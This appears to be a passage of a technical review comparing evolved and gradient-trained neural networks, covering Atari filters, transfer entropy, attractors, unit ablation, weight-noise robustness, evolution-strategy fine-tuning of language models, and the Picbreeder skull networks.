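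Every network receives the last four frames of the game in greyscale and passes them through three convolutional layers, which have the same shapes in every network. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, so each filter responds to one pattern wherever it appears. The later layers differ somewhat between methods; Ape-X, for example, splits its fully connected layer into two streams. The convolutional layers therefore allow the fairest comparison.

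First-layer filters are the easiest to inspect because they act directly on pixels. The filters of the ES and GA networks look less regular than those of the gradient-trained ones, even in games where the evolved networks score about as well. The similar scores matter because failed gradient runs on Venture also have random-looking filters. But Such and colleagues judged regularity by eye, from representative examples, rather than measuring it.

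For each network, they compared the size of the filter weights attached to the current frame with the size of those attached to the three earlier frames. The current frame had the largest weights in the four gradient-based methods they analysed, while no frame stood out in the ES and GA networks. Weight decay, a training term that keeps weights small, can't explain the difference, because the ES had such a term too.

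A person could also use this ratio of a DQN network's raw weights to guess which games need memory. Such and colleagues ranked the games by how much weight DQN's filters give to the past. An earlier study had used a more elaborate method to identify eight games in which DQN relies on memory. Three of those eight were among the top four in the new ranking, and six were among the top twelve. On average, the evolved filters don't allow such guesses.

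The GA's filters may look random because its mutations are too small and too few to reshape them. A first-layer filter has 8 × 8 × 4 = 256 weights, and under a common initialisation each starts with a typical size of 1/√256, or about 0.06. If the GA runs for a billion frames and a game lasts 5,000 frames, each of the 1,000 places in the population gets a million frames, enough for 200 generations. In that time, a line of descent accumulates random changes of about 0.002 × √200 ≈ 0.03 per weight. The final filter would then be mostly its random starting values plus some noise. Selection can favour a lucky sum of small changes, but it has little power to shape 256 separate weights into an edge detector. The collection includes copies of the networks from before training, so comparing them with the trained networks would test this estimate.

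In the ES, noise in the estimated direction causes drift in weights that have no effect on the score. Adam increases this drift in this collection because it scales each weight separately, which keeps useless weights moving about as fast as useful ones. The drift would show up directly in the filters.

### The submarine detector and the strategy behind it

Such and colleagues found the submarine unit in an Ape-X network by watching videos that show every activation alongside the game. They then collected the patches of the screen that excited the unit most, which showed submarines. A Rainbow network had a first-layer filter that responds to blinking objects. The submarine can blink before it runs out of oxygen, and the oxygen gauge blinks when it is low. The team found no unit like the submarine detector in the ES and GA networks, where the activations "seemed qualitatively more distributed".

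This is weak evidence about evolution, partly because watching videos is an informal way to search. In Seaquest, the player shoots fish and has to surface now and then for air. In all three runs of the ES, the GA and A2C, the networks dive to the bottom and shoot until the oxygen runs out. The value-based networks learned to do better. A network that stays at the bottom has little use for a unit that tracks the submarine's position, so the evolved networks may also lack one because of how they play.

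A2C could separate the two explanations because it uses gradients but plays with the same poor strategy as the evolved networks. If A2C's networks contain a submarine detector, the training method is the more likely cause of the difference, and if they don't, the strategy is. Such and colleagues do not report whether they contain one, but the networks are public.

The strategies differ in other games too. Such and colleagues trained an image classifier to identify, from a single frame, which algorithm was playing. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was between 0.73 and 0.96 in each of 13 games. Each method's networks therefore receive noticeably different screens as input, which causes part of any difference in their activations. Feeding identical frames to all the networks would remove this problem.

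Gradient-trained networks also differ from one another. Such and colleagues started from random images and adjusted the pixels until a chosen output unit responded as strongly as possible. For a Rainbow network playing Seaquest, the resulting image showed the seabed and places where a submarine might be, while the image for DQN showed nothing recognisable. The training target alone may explain the difference, since Rainbow's outputs predict a range of possible scores and DQN's predict an average.

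None of the findings about filters or units are controlled for performance. Such and colleagues also tested the methods by adding noise to the screen. The methods that learn a policy directly, including the two evolutionary ones, lost a smaller share of their own score than the value-based methods did, but the value-based methods had higher scores to begin with. Such and colleagues planned to control for this by repeating the test with the copies they had saved at human-level scores.

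### Measuring the flow of information between units

Hintze and Adami (2022), in *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, controlled for performance by keeping only networks that had learned the task perfectly. They trained small recurrent networks, with four inputs, 16 recurrent units and eight outputs, to identify which of eight blocks they had been shown. Each block is large or small, bright or dark, and on the left or the right. It appears for two of four time steps, early, in the middle or late, which makes 24 different sequences, and the network outputs its answer at the end.

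Hintze and Adami trained 50 networks with backpropagation and evolved another 50, each from its own population of 100. In the evolved populations, each weight had a 1% chance of mutating whenever a network was copied. A network's chance of reproducing grew by a factor of about 1.5 with each additional correct answer.

To find out how the networks pass information along, they used *transfer entropy*, which measures how much the present state of one unit helps to predict the next state of another, beyond what the second unit's own present state already predicts. Write xᵢ and xⱼ for the current states of units i and j, and x′ⱼ for the next state of j. Then

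TE(i→j) = Σ p(x′ⱼ, xⱼ, xᵢ) · log₂ [ p(x′ⱼ | xᵢ, xⱼ) / p(x′ⱼ | xⱼ) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of the three states. The fraction compares two predictions of j's next state, one that uses both units and one that uses only j.

Suppose unit i flips a fair coin at every step, and unit j copies the result one step later. Given only j's current state, the probability of its next state is 0.5, which is the denominator. Given i's current state as well, the probability is 1, which is the numerator. The fraction is always 2 and its base-2 logarithm is 1, so the transfer entropy is 1 bit.

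Now suppose both units alternate between 0 and 1 in step with each other. Unit i's state still predicts j's next state perfectly, but j's own state does so equally well, so the fraction is 1 and the transfer entropy is zero. The measure therefore doesn't count a shared rhythm as information passing between the units.

Transfer entropy from one unit to another can miss the joint influence of several units, as Hintze and Adami discuss. Suppose units a and b are independent random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and j's next state is a XOR b. Knowing a alone leaves j's next state at even odds, so the transfer entropy from a to j is zero, and the same is true of b. But a and b together determine j's next state, and the transfer entropy from the pair to j is 1 bit.

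In earlier work, Hintze and Adami had measured only pairs of units and found no difference between the two training methods. They therefore extended the measurement to sets of 1 to 15 source units, each set sending to a single target unit. Before measuring, they converted every activation to 0 if it was below that unit's median and to 1 if it was above.

### Bits per unit

As the source sets grew, the information they transferred increased more in the evolved networks than in those trained by backpropagation. Hintze and Adami then divided this information by the number of units in the set. Sets of three units transferred the most per unit in the evolved networks, compared with sets of two in the backpropagation networks. The evolved networks also transferred more per unit overall, which is what "more focused" in the title refers to. The phrase doesn't mean that fewer units transferred the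 information, since the most efficient sets were larger in the evolved networks.

Hintze and Adami think that larger sets protect information through redundancy, but redundancy would make the information per unit fall as sets grow. If three units hold copies of the same bit, each transfers 1 bit alone, and all three together still transfer only 1 bit, or a third of a bit per unit. If the information per unit instead rises up to sets of three, the units transfer more together than the sum of what they transfer separately. In the extreme case, XOR, each of the two units transfers nothing alone, but together they transfer 1 bit, or half a bit per unit.

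This suggests that the evolved networks are harder to read, because the more a network relies on combinations of units, the less can be learned by inspecting each unit separately. A linear probe might still recover the information, but transfer entropy cannot be used to tell whether a weighted sum of the units would be enough.

There are also reasons to doubt that the measure captures what these networks use. Hintze and Adami tested the importance of connections by adding noise to them, and found no correlation between a connection's importance and the transfer entropy it carried, for any size of set or either training method. The dataset is also small. Twenty-four sequences of four steps contain fewer than 100 transitions, while seven units that are each 0 or 1 have 128 joint states. With large sets, almost every transition can have its own joint state. The set then predicts the target because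 it identifies the situation, whether or not any information flows from those units to the target.

The distributions of recurrent weights were almost the same under the two methods. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions was 1.9 percentage points. With 12,800 weights in each group, even this small gap is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it is hardly visible in a plot. The evolved networks had somewhat more weights at zero.

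It is also unclear which optimiser Hintze and Adami used for gradient descent, because they name SGD in describing their method and Adam in their discussion. The choice could matter, since Adam favours the axes of individual weights and plain SGD does not.

A later method could look for specialised units more directly. Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, measure how much information about one property, such as a block's brightness, passes from input to output through a given set of units and through no others. They start with all the units and repeatedly drop the one whose removal loses the least information, which ranks the units by how much of that property they carry. They then set units to zero to see whether the network loses that property in particular. They applied this only to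 networks trained by gradients, and found that under less favourable conditions the information moves from unit to unit over time, so a search for specialised units at a single moment could miss some. The method does not depend on how a network was trained, so it would also work on the evolved ones.

### Similar dynamics, different activity

*Learning rule influences recurrent network representations but not attractor structure* (McMahan, Kleinman and Kao, 2021) compared 1,920 networks, each with 50 recurrent units, trained in four ways. Training stopped when accuracy passed 90%, so that the networks were similarly skilled. The first method was backpropagation with Adam, and the second was a genetic algorithm with a population of 50 that keeps its best five networks. The third was a Hebbian rule, which adjusts each connection according to how the two units it joins fire together and how well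 the trial went. The fourth, full-FORCE, trains a network to imitate the activity of a second, random network that receives the correct answers as input.

In the simplest task, the network receives a noisy stream of numbers and outputs whether its average is positive or negative. In the harder versions, it receives two to six streams and a cue indicating which one to use. The two-stream version resembles the task on which all 40 of Qian and Pehlevan's ordinary networks reached the same solution.

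McMahan and colleagues compared the networks' *attractors*, the states at which a network's activity settles while its input stays constant. These reveal how a network stores its running total. The researchers also compared the activity itself, by reducing each network's activity to the few directions that carry most of the variation and then looking for the linear transformations that make the activity of two networks correlate best.

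Each comparison has a silhouette score, which measures how well the networks separate into groups by training method. The score compares a network's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other group. If these distances are 0.1 and 0.2, the score is (0.2 − 0.1)/0.2 = 0.5. A score near zero means the groups overlap.

In the simplest task and the two-stream version, the activity of networks trained by backpropagation, the GA and full-FORCE largely overlapped, while the Hebbian networks were more scattered. With more than two streams, neither the Hebbian rule nor full-FORCE reached 90% accuracy, which left backpropagation and the GA:

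| Number of streams | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette score for activity | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Silhouette score for attractors | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As the task gets harder, evolved and gradient-trained networks represent it in increasingly different ways, but their attractors stay alike.

Qian and Pehlevan's experiment left open whether their networks all reached the same mechanism because gradient descent is biased towards it or because most of the weight settings that solve the task produce it. McMahan and colleagues' GA networks reached the same kind of attractors as the gradient-trained ones, which favours the second explanation, at least for this family of tasks.

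Of all the results in these studies, the one for activity comes closest to measuring linear readability. If a linear transformation turned one network's activity into another's, any probe that worked on the first would have an equivalent on the second. The growing distance therefore suggests that probes might perform differently on the two kinds of network. But a distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which network is easier to read. The measure may also understate the differences, because McMahan and colleagues take the highest correlation that a transformation can reach, and all successful networks share at least one direction, the one that encodes the answer.

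The attractors did depend on the learning rule when the task was easy. When McMahan and colleagues varied the noise in the single-stream task, the silhouette score for attractors was 0.45 at the lowest noise level and −0.03 at the highest. With low noise, the networks they illustrate have one resting state when the input stops, so they slowly forget their total. With high noise they have two, one for positive and one for negative, and can hold the answer indefinitely. Networks can solve an easy task either way, and the learning rules differ in which solution they find, but a hard task leaves fewer solutions that work.

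Gradient descent and evolution may differ in whether they change the recurrent weights of spiking networks, whose units communicate by all-or-nothing pulses as neurons do. *Task success in trained spiking neural network models* reports that spiking networks trained by backpropagation without extra constraints kept their initial recurrent weights and learned only to read an answer from the activity that their random connections already produced. When the same researchers used an evolutionary algorithm, the recurrent weights did change, and the researchers concluded that backpropagation had caused the earlier result. But the evolved networks learned a different task, which could also explain the difference.

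The difference may arise because a pulse has no useful derivative. Qu (2024), in *Evolutionary algorithms support recurrent plasticity in spiking neural network models*, explains that backpropagation therefore has to use an approximate gradient at every time step. In this case, gradient training left the recurrent part with only the structure it had by chance, so there was little to read in its weights.

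### Switching units off

Konomi and Sacha (2014), in *Influence of the learning method in the performance of feedforward neural networks*, trained small networks with one hidden layer of six to twelve units on five standard classification problems, using backpropagation and an evolutionary algorithm, with 20 runs of each. The evolutionary algorithm had a population of only ten and used recombination, giving each child a weighted average of its parents' weights. After training, they switched off each hidden unit in turn and recorded the average accuracy.

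| Data set | Always choosing the commonest class | Backpropagation, intact → one unit off | Evolution, intact → one unit off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 65.5% | 88.4% → 62.2% | 96.5% → 94.3% |
| Credit approval | 55.5% | 65.3% → 52.5% | 82.9% → 75.7% |
| Diabetes | 65.2% | 48.1% → 41.6% | 72.2% → 62.6% |
| Horse colic | 61.5% | 78.9% → 58.3% | 82.6% → 72.7% |
| Sonar | 51.3% | 82.5% → 70.5% | 94.6% → 86.9% |

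The evolved networks lost fewer points on every data set except diabetes. On the breast cancer data, evolved networks missing two units still averaged 89.7%, slightly better than the intact backpropagation networks.

However, the backpropagation networks performed poorly even before they were damaged. On the diabetes data they were right less than half the time, while always giving the more common answer would have been right 65% of the time. Konomi and Sacha had already trained them ten times longer on this data set because they converged poorly. A network that barely separates two classes can easily stop separating them when it loses a unit, whatever method trained it. Attributing the difference to the search method would require comparing networks of equal accuracy, as Hintze and Adami did.

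If the result holds up, the evolved networks spread their work over more units. If each unit had a separate job, losing one would remove one particular ability. When the loss of any unit does little harm, either the units duplicate each other's work or some of them do nothing. This kind of robustness therefore works against specialised units.

Recombination is another possible cause. When a child's weights lie between those of its parents, selection may favour weights that still work after averaging, but Konomi and Sacha did not test this by running the algorithm without recombination.

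### Why the results on weight noise disagree

Three of the comparisons added random noise to the weights, and each gave a different ranking. In one of them, Lehman and colleagues trained networks to control a simulated walking robot.

| Comparison | Where the noise went | Size of the GA's mutations | Does the GA protect its best network? | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman and colleagues | All weights | 0.00224, every weight | Yes | ES, then the gradient method, then the GA |
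| Such and colleagues | Convolutional weights | 0.002, every weight | Yes | The two policy-gradient methods |
| Hintze and Adami | Selected recurrent weights | About 0.32, 1% of weights | No | GA |

Differences in the GAs' settings probably explain most of the disagreement about GAs. The network in Hintze and Adami's study has nearly 500 weights and biases, so each copy carries about five mutations, which are large compared with the weights, and no network survives unchanged. A network that gets 24 answers right but whose copies usually lose two of them will leave fewer descendants than one whose copies keep all 24, because each lost answer cuts a copy's chance of reproducing by about a third. Selection therefore favours networks that withstand mutation, which is survival of the flattest again. The other two GAs use tiny mutations and keep their best networks unchanged, so they put hardly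 any selection pressure on robustness.

Hintze and Adami conclude that neuroevolution optimises both a network's structure and its function, while backpropagation optimises only its function. However, their fitness measure contains no term for structure, and mutation strong enough to break fragile networks would be sufficient to produce the robustness they found.

If this explanation is right, the networks from Hintze and Adami's GA should lose some or all of their advantage when the GA copies its best network unchanged into each generation or uses much smaller mutations, which would be easy to test.

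The ES results are harder to explain. ES used noise of the same size, 0.02, in the Atari collection and in the robot study, yet its networks were the most robust in the robot study and less robust than those of the two policy-gradient methods in Atari. Such and colleagues had expected the evolutionary methods to be more robust because they train by perturbing weights. They describe the result as tentative and say that there was no "incontrovertible trend".

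Differences in weight size could explain it, because the ES in the Atari collection penalizes large weights, and noise of a fixed size disturbs small weights more. Dividing the noise by the typical weight size in each layer would remove this effect, though making one layer's weights larger and the next layer's smaller in a ReLU network could still hide some of it.

The noise tests also differed. Such and colleagues perturbed only the convolutional weights, because the later layers vary between algorithms, and averaged over many games in which the methods had reached different scores. Lehman and colleagues perturbed every weight and compared networks with equal scores, so their experiment is better controlled, though it covers only one task.

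Hintze and Adami's noise was also unusual. At each step they added a random number between 0 and an upper limit, which they raised as far as 4. Because this noise is always positive, it pushes every affected weight upward, so their test partly measures how well a network tolerates a steady shift in one direction. Noise centred on zero might give a different ranking.

### Concentrated or spread out

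The results on concentration conflict mostly because the researchers defined it differently. Such and colleagues looked for single units that stand for something recognisable and found none in evolved networks. Hintze and Adami measured bits per unit in randomly chosen sets and found more bits per unit in evolved networks, with larger sets the most efficient. Both results could hold for the same network if every unit contributed to many joint signals and no unit had a function that a person could name. Konomi and Sacha's evolved networks also fit this explanation, since losing one unit usually did little harm.

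Network size and task could still matter. A recurrent network with 16 units has to fit three properties of a block, their timing and the running computation into 16 numbers, so its units may have to share work under any training method. An Atari network has far more units and a screen full of separate objects, so some objects can each have their own unit. The two kinds of network have not been measured in enough of the same ways to separate this explanation from the effect of the search method. Measuring transfer entropy in the Atari networks would not help much, since most of them have no recurrent connections and keep nothing from one step to the next. Counting specialised units in Hintze and Adami's recurrent networks would be more informative.

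Later comparisons of evolution and gradient descent have mostly been about performance. *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* (Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) compares several evolutionary methods with PPO, a policy-gradient method, on series of increasingly difficult tasks. In one series, the network computes the parity of two bits (their XOR), then of three bits, and so on. A modular network could reuse its two-bit solution, because the parity of three bits is the XOR of the third bit with the XOR of the first two.

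NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with a minimal network and adds units and connections as it goes, did well on many of these series, and PPO did worse than the better evolutionary methods. HyperNEAT, in which a small evolved network generates the weights of a larger one and tends to produce symmetric and repeated patterns, was better at escaping dead ends but poor at carrying skills from one task to the next, so structured weights did not guarantee reusable skills. Many of evolution's advantages disappeared when the robot's body became more complex. Analyzing the inner workings of the successful parity networks would show whether they contain a copied XOR.

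### Fine-tuning language models without gradients

All these networks are tiny compared with the language models that Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned with an ES in 2025. Their ES needs only 30 variants per update. It outscored reinforcement-learning methods across models of different sizes on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Also in 2025, Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues reduced the computation needed for each variant by building the noise for a weight matrix from the product of two much thinner matrices, which makes far larger populations practical.

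For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, ordinary noise takes about 16.8 million random numbers per variant. Making the noise by multiplying a random column by a random row takes 8,192, but each variant then changes the matrix only by a pattern of rank 1. This does not by itself push the model towards low rank, because an update adds up the patterns of all the variants, and with thousands of variants the sum can have full rank.

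It is surprising that 30 variants are enough. Combining n random vectors in a space of d weights gives a direction whose correlation with the true gradient is at most about √(n/d). For the digit network of Zhang and colleagues, with 10,000 variants and 3.3 million weights, this limit is about 5.5%, close to the 3.9% they measured. For a model with a billion weights and 30 variants, it is less than 0.02%, so almost all of each step is random movement. The method probably works because a pretrained model is already close to good answers and small changes to its weights in most directions barely affect what it does.

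These studies evaluated the models by their answers, and nobody seems to have compared the internals of a model fine-tuned by an evolution strategy with those of a copy fine-tuned by gradients. Any linear features in Qiu and colleagues' models probably formed during gradient-based pretraining.

To estimate how the random movement would affect such features, suppose an ES leaves each weight of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with a random change of size 0.001, and the matrix receives an activation of length 1. The change in the output is typically 0.001 in any single direction, and its total length is 0.001 × √4,096 = 0.064. If the output normally has a length of about 1, the activations move by more than 6% of that length, but the reading of a linear probe, which measures one direction, changes by only 0.1% of it.

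Random drift therefore harms linear readability much less than its total size suggests, because it spreads over thousands of directions that the probe ignores. Tests that compare whole activation vectors would detect the drift long before a probe lost accuracy. However, the estimate covers only a single matrix. In a real model, the disturbance passes through dozens of layers, some of which may amplify it.

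## The Picbreeder images and the networks that produce them

The comparisons so far had to describe networks' internals with statistics, because nobody can check what a hidden unit in those networks does for every possible input. This can be done for some small networks that draw pictures. Users of the website Picbreeder evolved some of these networks, and Kumar and colleagues trained others with SGD to draw the same pictures. The contrast between the two sets is the most vivid evidence that gradient descent produces disorderly internals, but the sets differ in more than the method that produced them.

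### Coordinates in, colour out

A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) draws an image one pixel at a time. Its inputs are the pixel's horizontal position x and vertical position y, each running from −1 to 1, its distance from the centre, and a constant. Its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Each network draws only one image, which shows its response to every possible input.

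A hidden unit can also be drawn as an image, by colouring each pixel according to the unit's activation there. The image shows everything the unit computes. A unit in a language model can't be drawn this way because the model has far too many possible inputs.

CPPNs mix several activation functions, including a sine and a Gaussian. The sine produces repeating patterns. The Gaussian, 2e^(−x²) − 1, has the same value at x and −x, so a unit that computes Gaussian(x) produces a left-right symmetric picture. So does any later unit that takes its input only from symmetric units.

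Suppose we want a network to draw two bright vertical stripes, at x = −0.5 and x = 0.5. One solution computes u = Gaussian(x), which is about 0.56 at both positions, and passes it to a second unit, Gaussian(10u − 5.6), which peaks wherever u is 0.56. Another solution uses one unit per stripe, Gaussian(15x + 7.5) for the left and Gaussian(15x − 7.5) for the right, and adds the two. The two networks draw nearly identical images. But changing −5.6 to −4 in the first network moves both stripes outwards, to about ±0.60, while changing −7.5 to −9 in the second moves only the right stripe. Both units' images are symmetric in the first network, but each unit in the second draws a single stripe off to one side.

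### How users bred the images

A Picbreeder user saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and received 15 new ones. Anyone could publish a favourite, and other users could continue from it. The surviving archive covers 2008 to about 2016 and has 9,758 published images with their ancestry. Half of the sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer.

Picbreeder produced the networks behind its images with a version of NEAT, an evolutionary method that stores a network as a list of units and a list of connections. Mutations change a weight, add a connection, or split a connection by putting a new unit in the middle. NEAT numbers each new unit and connection when it first appears so that it can match corresponding parts when it recombines two parents. Picbreeder's first networks had five connections and one hidden unit.

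The skull took 74 generations to evolve. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, describe its ancestors as resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Left-right symmetry appeared between generations 20 and 36, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything like a skull. Kumar and colleagues argue that this order explains why the network is tidy, because everything evolution added later could build on the symmetry.

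### The same skull from random weights

Kumar and colleagues randomised the weights of the evolved skull network and ran SGD on its original, irregular wiring, but all three attempts got stuck. So they converted the network into ordinary layers, a step they call layerization. They sorted the units so that each one comes after the units it depends on. Where a later layer uses an earlier value, extra units with the identity function pass it along unchanged. For example, a value from layer 3 that layer 9 uses gets a copy in every layer from 4 to 8. The converted network computes exactly what the original did.

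They then kept this architecture, including its mixture of activation functions, replaced the weights with random ones, and trained the network to reproduce the skull. Every training step used all 65,536 pixels of the 256 × 256 image, so although the method is called SGD, the only randomness was in the starting weights. After 100,000 steps, the network's image looked the same as the original.

The pictures of individual units differ between the two networks. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some units correspond to the overall shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose or the mouth. Only 24 of its pictures are distinct, since the rest are copies passed along by identity units. In the SGD network, the pictures are full of fine, irregular detail, and the two halves of the skull are not symmetric in any of the 12 hidden layers, only at the output.

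Besides the weight that opens the mouth, the evolved skull network has a weight that closes one eye, which breaks the symmetry but leaves a recognisable skull. Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison between evolved and SGD networks with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit. In the SGD apple network, sweeping a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem.

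### Fractured and unified

Kumar and colleagues call internals like those of the SGD networks a fractured entangled representation (FER). The second stripe network is fractured because it stores the position of each stripe separately. It would also be entangled if it drew a mouth with a unit that took input from the right-stripe unit, because moving that stripe would then distort the mouth. The opposite is a unified factored representation (UFR), which represents each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. Kumar and colleagues compare FER to code copied and pasted into many files, and UFR to a program that defines each function once.

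According to Lehman and Stanley, UFR is rare among the representations that solve a given problem. If so, the earlier argument about shares of weight space implies that a random network that happened to draw the skull would almost certainly be fractured. A search with no preference for UFR would also usually end at a fractured network, whether or not it used gradients.

Neither term has a numerical definition, and Kumar and colleagues judged the pictures by eye. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates FER more formally, as the case where two representations match on every observed output but differ when someone intervenes on them. This definition doesn't establish which of the two is better.

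Symmetry, at least, is easy to measure by correlating a unit's picture with its mirror image. The correlation is 1 for Gaussian(x) and about −0.09 for the right-stripe unit. Xu (2026), whose work Sheppard and colleagues cite, instead measures the total variation of such networks, which is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Averages of either measure over many images and random seeds would be harder to dispute than a few selected pictures.

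### Rotations, ReLUs and probes

Kumar and colleagues made two checks on whether a rotation would reveal order in the SGD network. They first applied principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces a layer's units with new axes, ordered by how much the activations vary along each one. The resulting pictures looked slightly better organised but much less orderly than those of the evolved network. This check is limited because the activations may vary very little along a meaningful direction, and PCA could then miss it.

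As a second check, Kumar and colleagues chose a random layer and a random column of its weight matrix, then moved the whole column along a random direction. This amounts to sweeping a single weight after a random rotation. The evolved skull still changed in sensible ways and mostly kept its symmetry, while the SGD skull lost its structure.

The third check was whether the unusual mixture of activation functions caused the disorder. Kumar and colleagues trained standard ReLU networks on all three images, and the internals were still disorderly. In the ReLU skull network, many unit pictures look like skulls covered in fine noise, which cancels out at the end.

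These checks make a simple rotation an unlikely explanation, but none of them is a linear probe. A linear probe would test whether some weighted sum of a layer's unit pictures matches a chosen picture, such as a mask of the mouth. If the chosen picture is the finished skull, the last hidden layer of either network must pass, because the output is computed from a weighted sum of that layer.

Linear readability and UFR can conflict. In the unified stripe network, both hidden pictures are symmetric, so every weighted sum of them is symmetric too, and no linear probe of the hidden units can tell left from right. In the fractured network, a probe can do so easily, because one unit responds only on the left and the other only on the right. The skull comparison is therefore evidence about how a network reacts to changes, but it provides little evidence about which concepts a probe could recover.

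### The same algorithm with a target

Fourteen years before the skull comparison, Woolley and Stanley ran an experiment that amounts to the control it lacked. They took six images from Picbreeder and used the same NEAT software to evolve them again, this time with a program as the selector. Fitness measured how closely a candidate matched the target's pixels and the differences between neighbouring pixels. They did 20 runs per image, each with a population of 150 and up to 30,000 generations. They counted a run as successful if its fitness passed 0.75 out of 1, a threshold they judged reasonable after looking at the resulting images.

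| Target | Original on Picbreeder: generations, functions, connections | Successful runs out of 20 | Successful runs, average: generations, functions, connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1, 6, 5 | 14 | 3,774, 19.5, 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12, 7, 7 | 11 | 3,500, 20.3, 26.4 |
| Eye | 12, 10, 16 | 1 | 4,840, 18, 24 |
| Warp | 5, 9, 12 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90, 25, 75 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74, 23, 57 | 0 | – |

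The algorithm failed completely on the three hardest images, and on the others it produced larger networks than the originals. A full run evaluated 4.5 million candidates, whereas the 74 generations leading to the skull involved about 1,100. This comparison favors Picbreeder because the skull is one success chosen from thousands of images. Woolley and Stanley point out that users who start with a particular image in mind often find the site frustrating, and that evolving the skull again from scratch would be virtually impossible even for a person.

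Woolley and Stanley blame the use of a target image for these results. A single user bred the original eye in 12 generations, and the early images in that sequence look nothing like an eye, so a program that rewards resemblance would have discarded them. The one successful run towards the eye passed through images that resembled it and improved them piece by piece. They think each improvement adds a little structure, which bloats the networks. A preliminary test supports part of this account. When they gave the algorithm the right wiring for the simplest image and left only five weights to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations. The fitness measure could therefore guide the search once the wiring was right.

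The published network sizes suggest another reason for the bloat. Woolley and Stanley illustrate ten skull runs, all of which failed. The best networks from these runs have 16 to 25 functions and 22 to 29 connections, while the original skull's network has 57 connections. Most of the illustrated networks have around 20 functions, whatever the target, so their size may depend more on thousands of generations of structural mutation than on the image. "Bloated" describes only the results for the three simpler targets.

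Size is also only one aspect of readability, and Woolley and Stanley published no unit pictures or weight sweeps. Kumar and colleagues say only that the result "hints at FER". Together, the two studies fill three of the four possible combinations:

| | Fixed target | No fixed target |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Near-perfect copies with disorderly internals | No established method |
| Evolutionary search (NEAT) | Failure on complex images, larger networks on simple ones | Orderly internals in the images studied |

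The skull comparison sets the top-left cell against the bottom-right one, so both the search method and the target change. The bottom row holds the search method fixed, and there the target seems to matter a lot. The left-hand column holds the target fixed, but evolution never produced a skull there whose internals could be compared with those of the SGD skull. Kumar and colleagues similarly suggest that the open-ended search may matter more than the difference between NEAT and SGD. They use "conventional SGD" to mean SGD on a fixed architecture with a single target.

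Other experiments fall between the two columns. Some evolve circuits towards goals that keep changing, while others keep the target fixed but preserve a wide variety of candidates. According to *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Gaier and colleagues found in 2019 that preserving this variety helps evolution reach Picbreeder images.

### What the selectors rewarded

Picbreeder's users had no fixed target, but they had preferences. People like symmetry, and Kumar and colleagues accept that users probably chose regular images early because they found them attractive. This preference does not by itself explain why the evolved networks are tidy inside, because users never saw the hidden units and the SGD network had to match the same symmetric skull.

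Users' choice of images could have favored tidy networks through heredity. Users chose among mutants, so a network whose mutants looked good was more likely to have descendants. Suppose half of a tidy network's mutants are attractive, but only one in 20 of a messy network's. A screen of 15 mutants then has an almost 100% chance of including at least one attractive mutant for the tidy network, and a 54% chance for the messy one. If a line of descent ends as soon as a screen has no attractive mutants, the tidy line almost certainly survives ten generations, while the messy line has about one chance in 500. Selection therefore depends on how a network varies under mutation, which is what a weight sweep measures.

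This goes beyond the robustness that mutation or a wide ES can favour. With a fixed target, an ES optimises the average score of a network's variants, so the ideal network's variants all draw the same skull. Picbreeder's users could select a variant in which the skull winks, but an ES would score it lower than a variant that leaves the image unchanged.

Huizinga, Stanley and Clune studied this effect in 2018. According to Kumar and colleagues, the three researchers searched the evolved networks systematically with a software tool for sweeping weights, and found that orderly variation was common. One weight might control the size of an apple, for example, and another the angle of its stem. They also found that the networks resisted harmful mutations. Kumar and colleagues present only three of the 9,758 archived images in detail, and they selected the sweeps that appear in their paper. They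 say they tried to show both methods in their best light while keeping the examples representative, and they have published every sweep for all three images, so anyone could count how many are orderly. The 2018 study extends the evidence to more images, but it isn't an independent check because Stanley and Clune co-wrote both papers.

The SGD runs also lacked this filter, because they produced no offspring to select from. A gradient-trained network might vary in a more orderly way if training rewarded that directly.

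Some evidence suggests that human taste isn't necessary. Novelty search is an evolutionary method that rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, not for reaching the goal. Woolley and Stanley report that on mazes where heading towards the exit leads into dead ends, novelty search found solutions more often than search with an objective, and with smaller networks. However, as in their own experiment, this evidence concerns the size of the networks.

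### Vision-language models as breeders

For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, the company Sakana AI and collaborators at MIT and NYU tested the role of human taste in Picbreeder by replacing the humans with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. They rebuilt Picbreeder with NEAT, 15 images per generation, and an archive from which the models could choose an image to continue from. Each session lasted 20 generations, and a full run had 2,000 sessions.

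The models' archives were less varied than the human one. The models kept producing the same few forms, and in some runs they published many near-identical images of soda cans. Giving each session one of 1,000 written personalities, such as a preference for images that evoke campfire smoke, raised the variety of subjects to about the human level. But it also filled 10–20% of the archive with noisy patterns that people could not interpret.

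One model evolved a cruder skull, and the team examined its network. They added values between −1 and 1 to each weight in turn and displayed the weights that changed the image most. Most of the changes were smooth, and most of the altered images still looked like skulls, unlike those from the SGD network. But no weight cleanly controlled a feature a person would name, such as the opening of the mouth. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) describes this skull's network as less fractured than the SGD one and less cleanly separated into features than the human-bred one.

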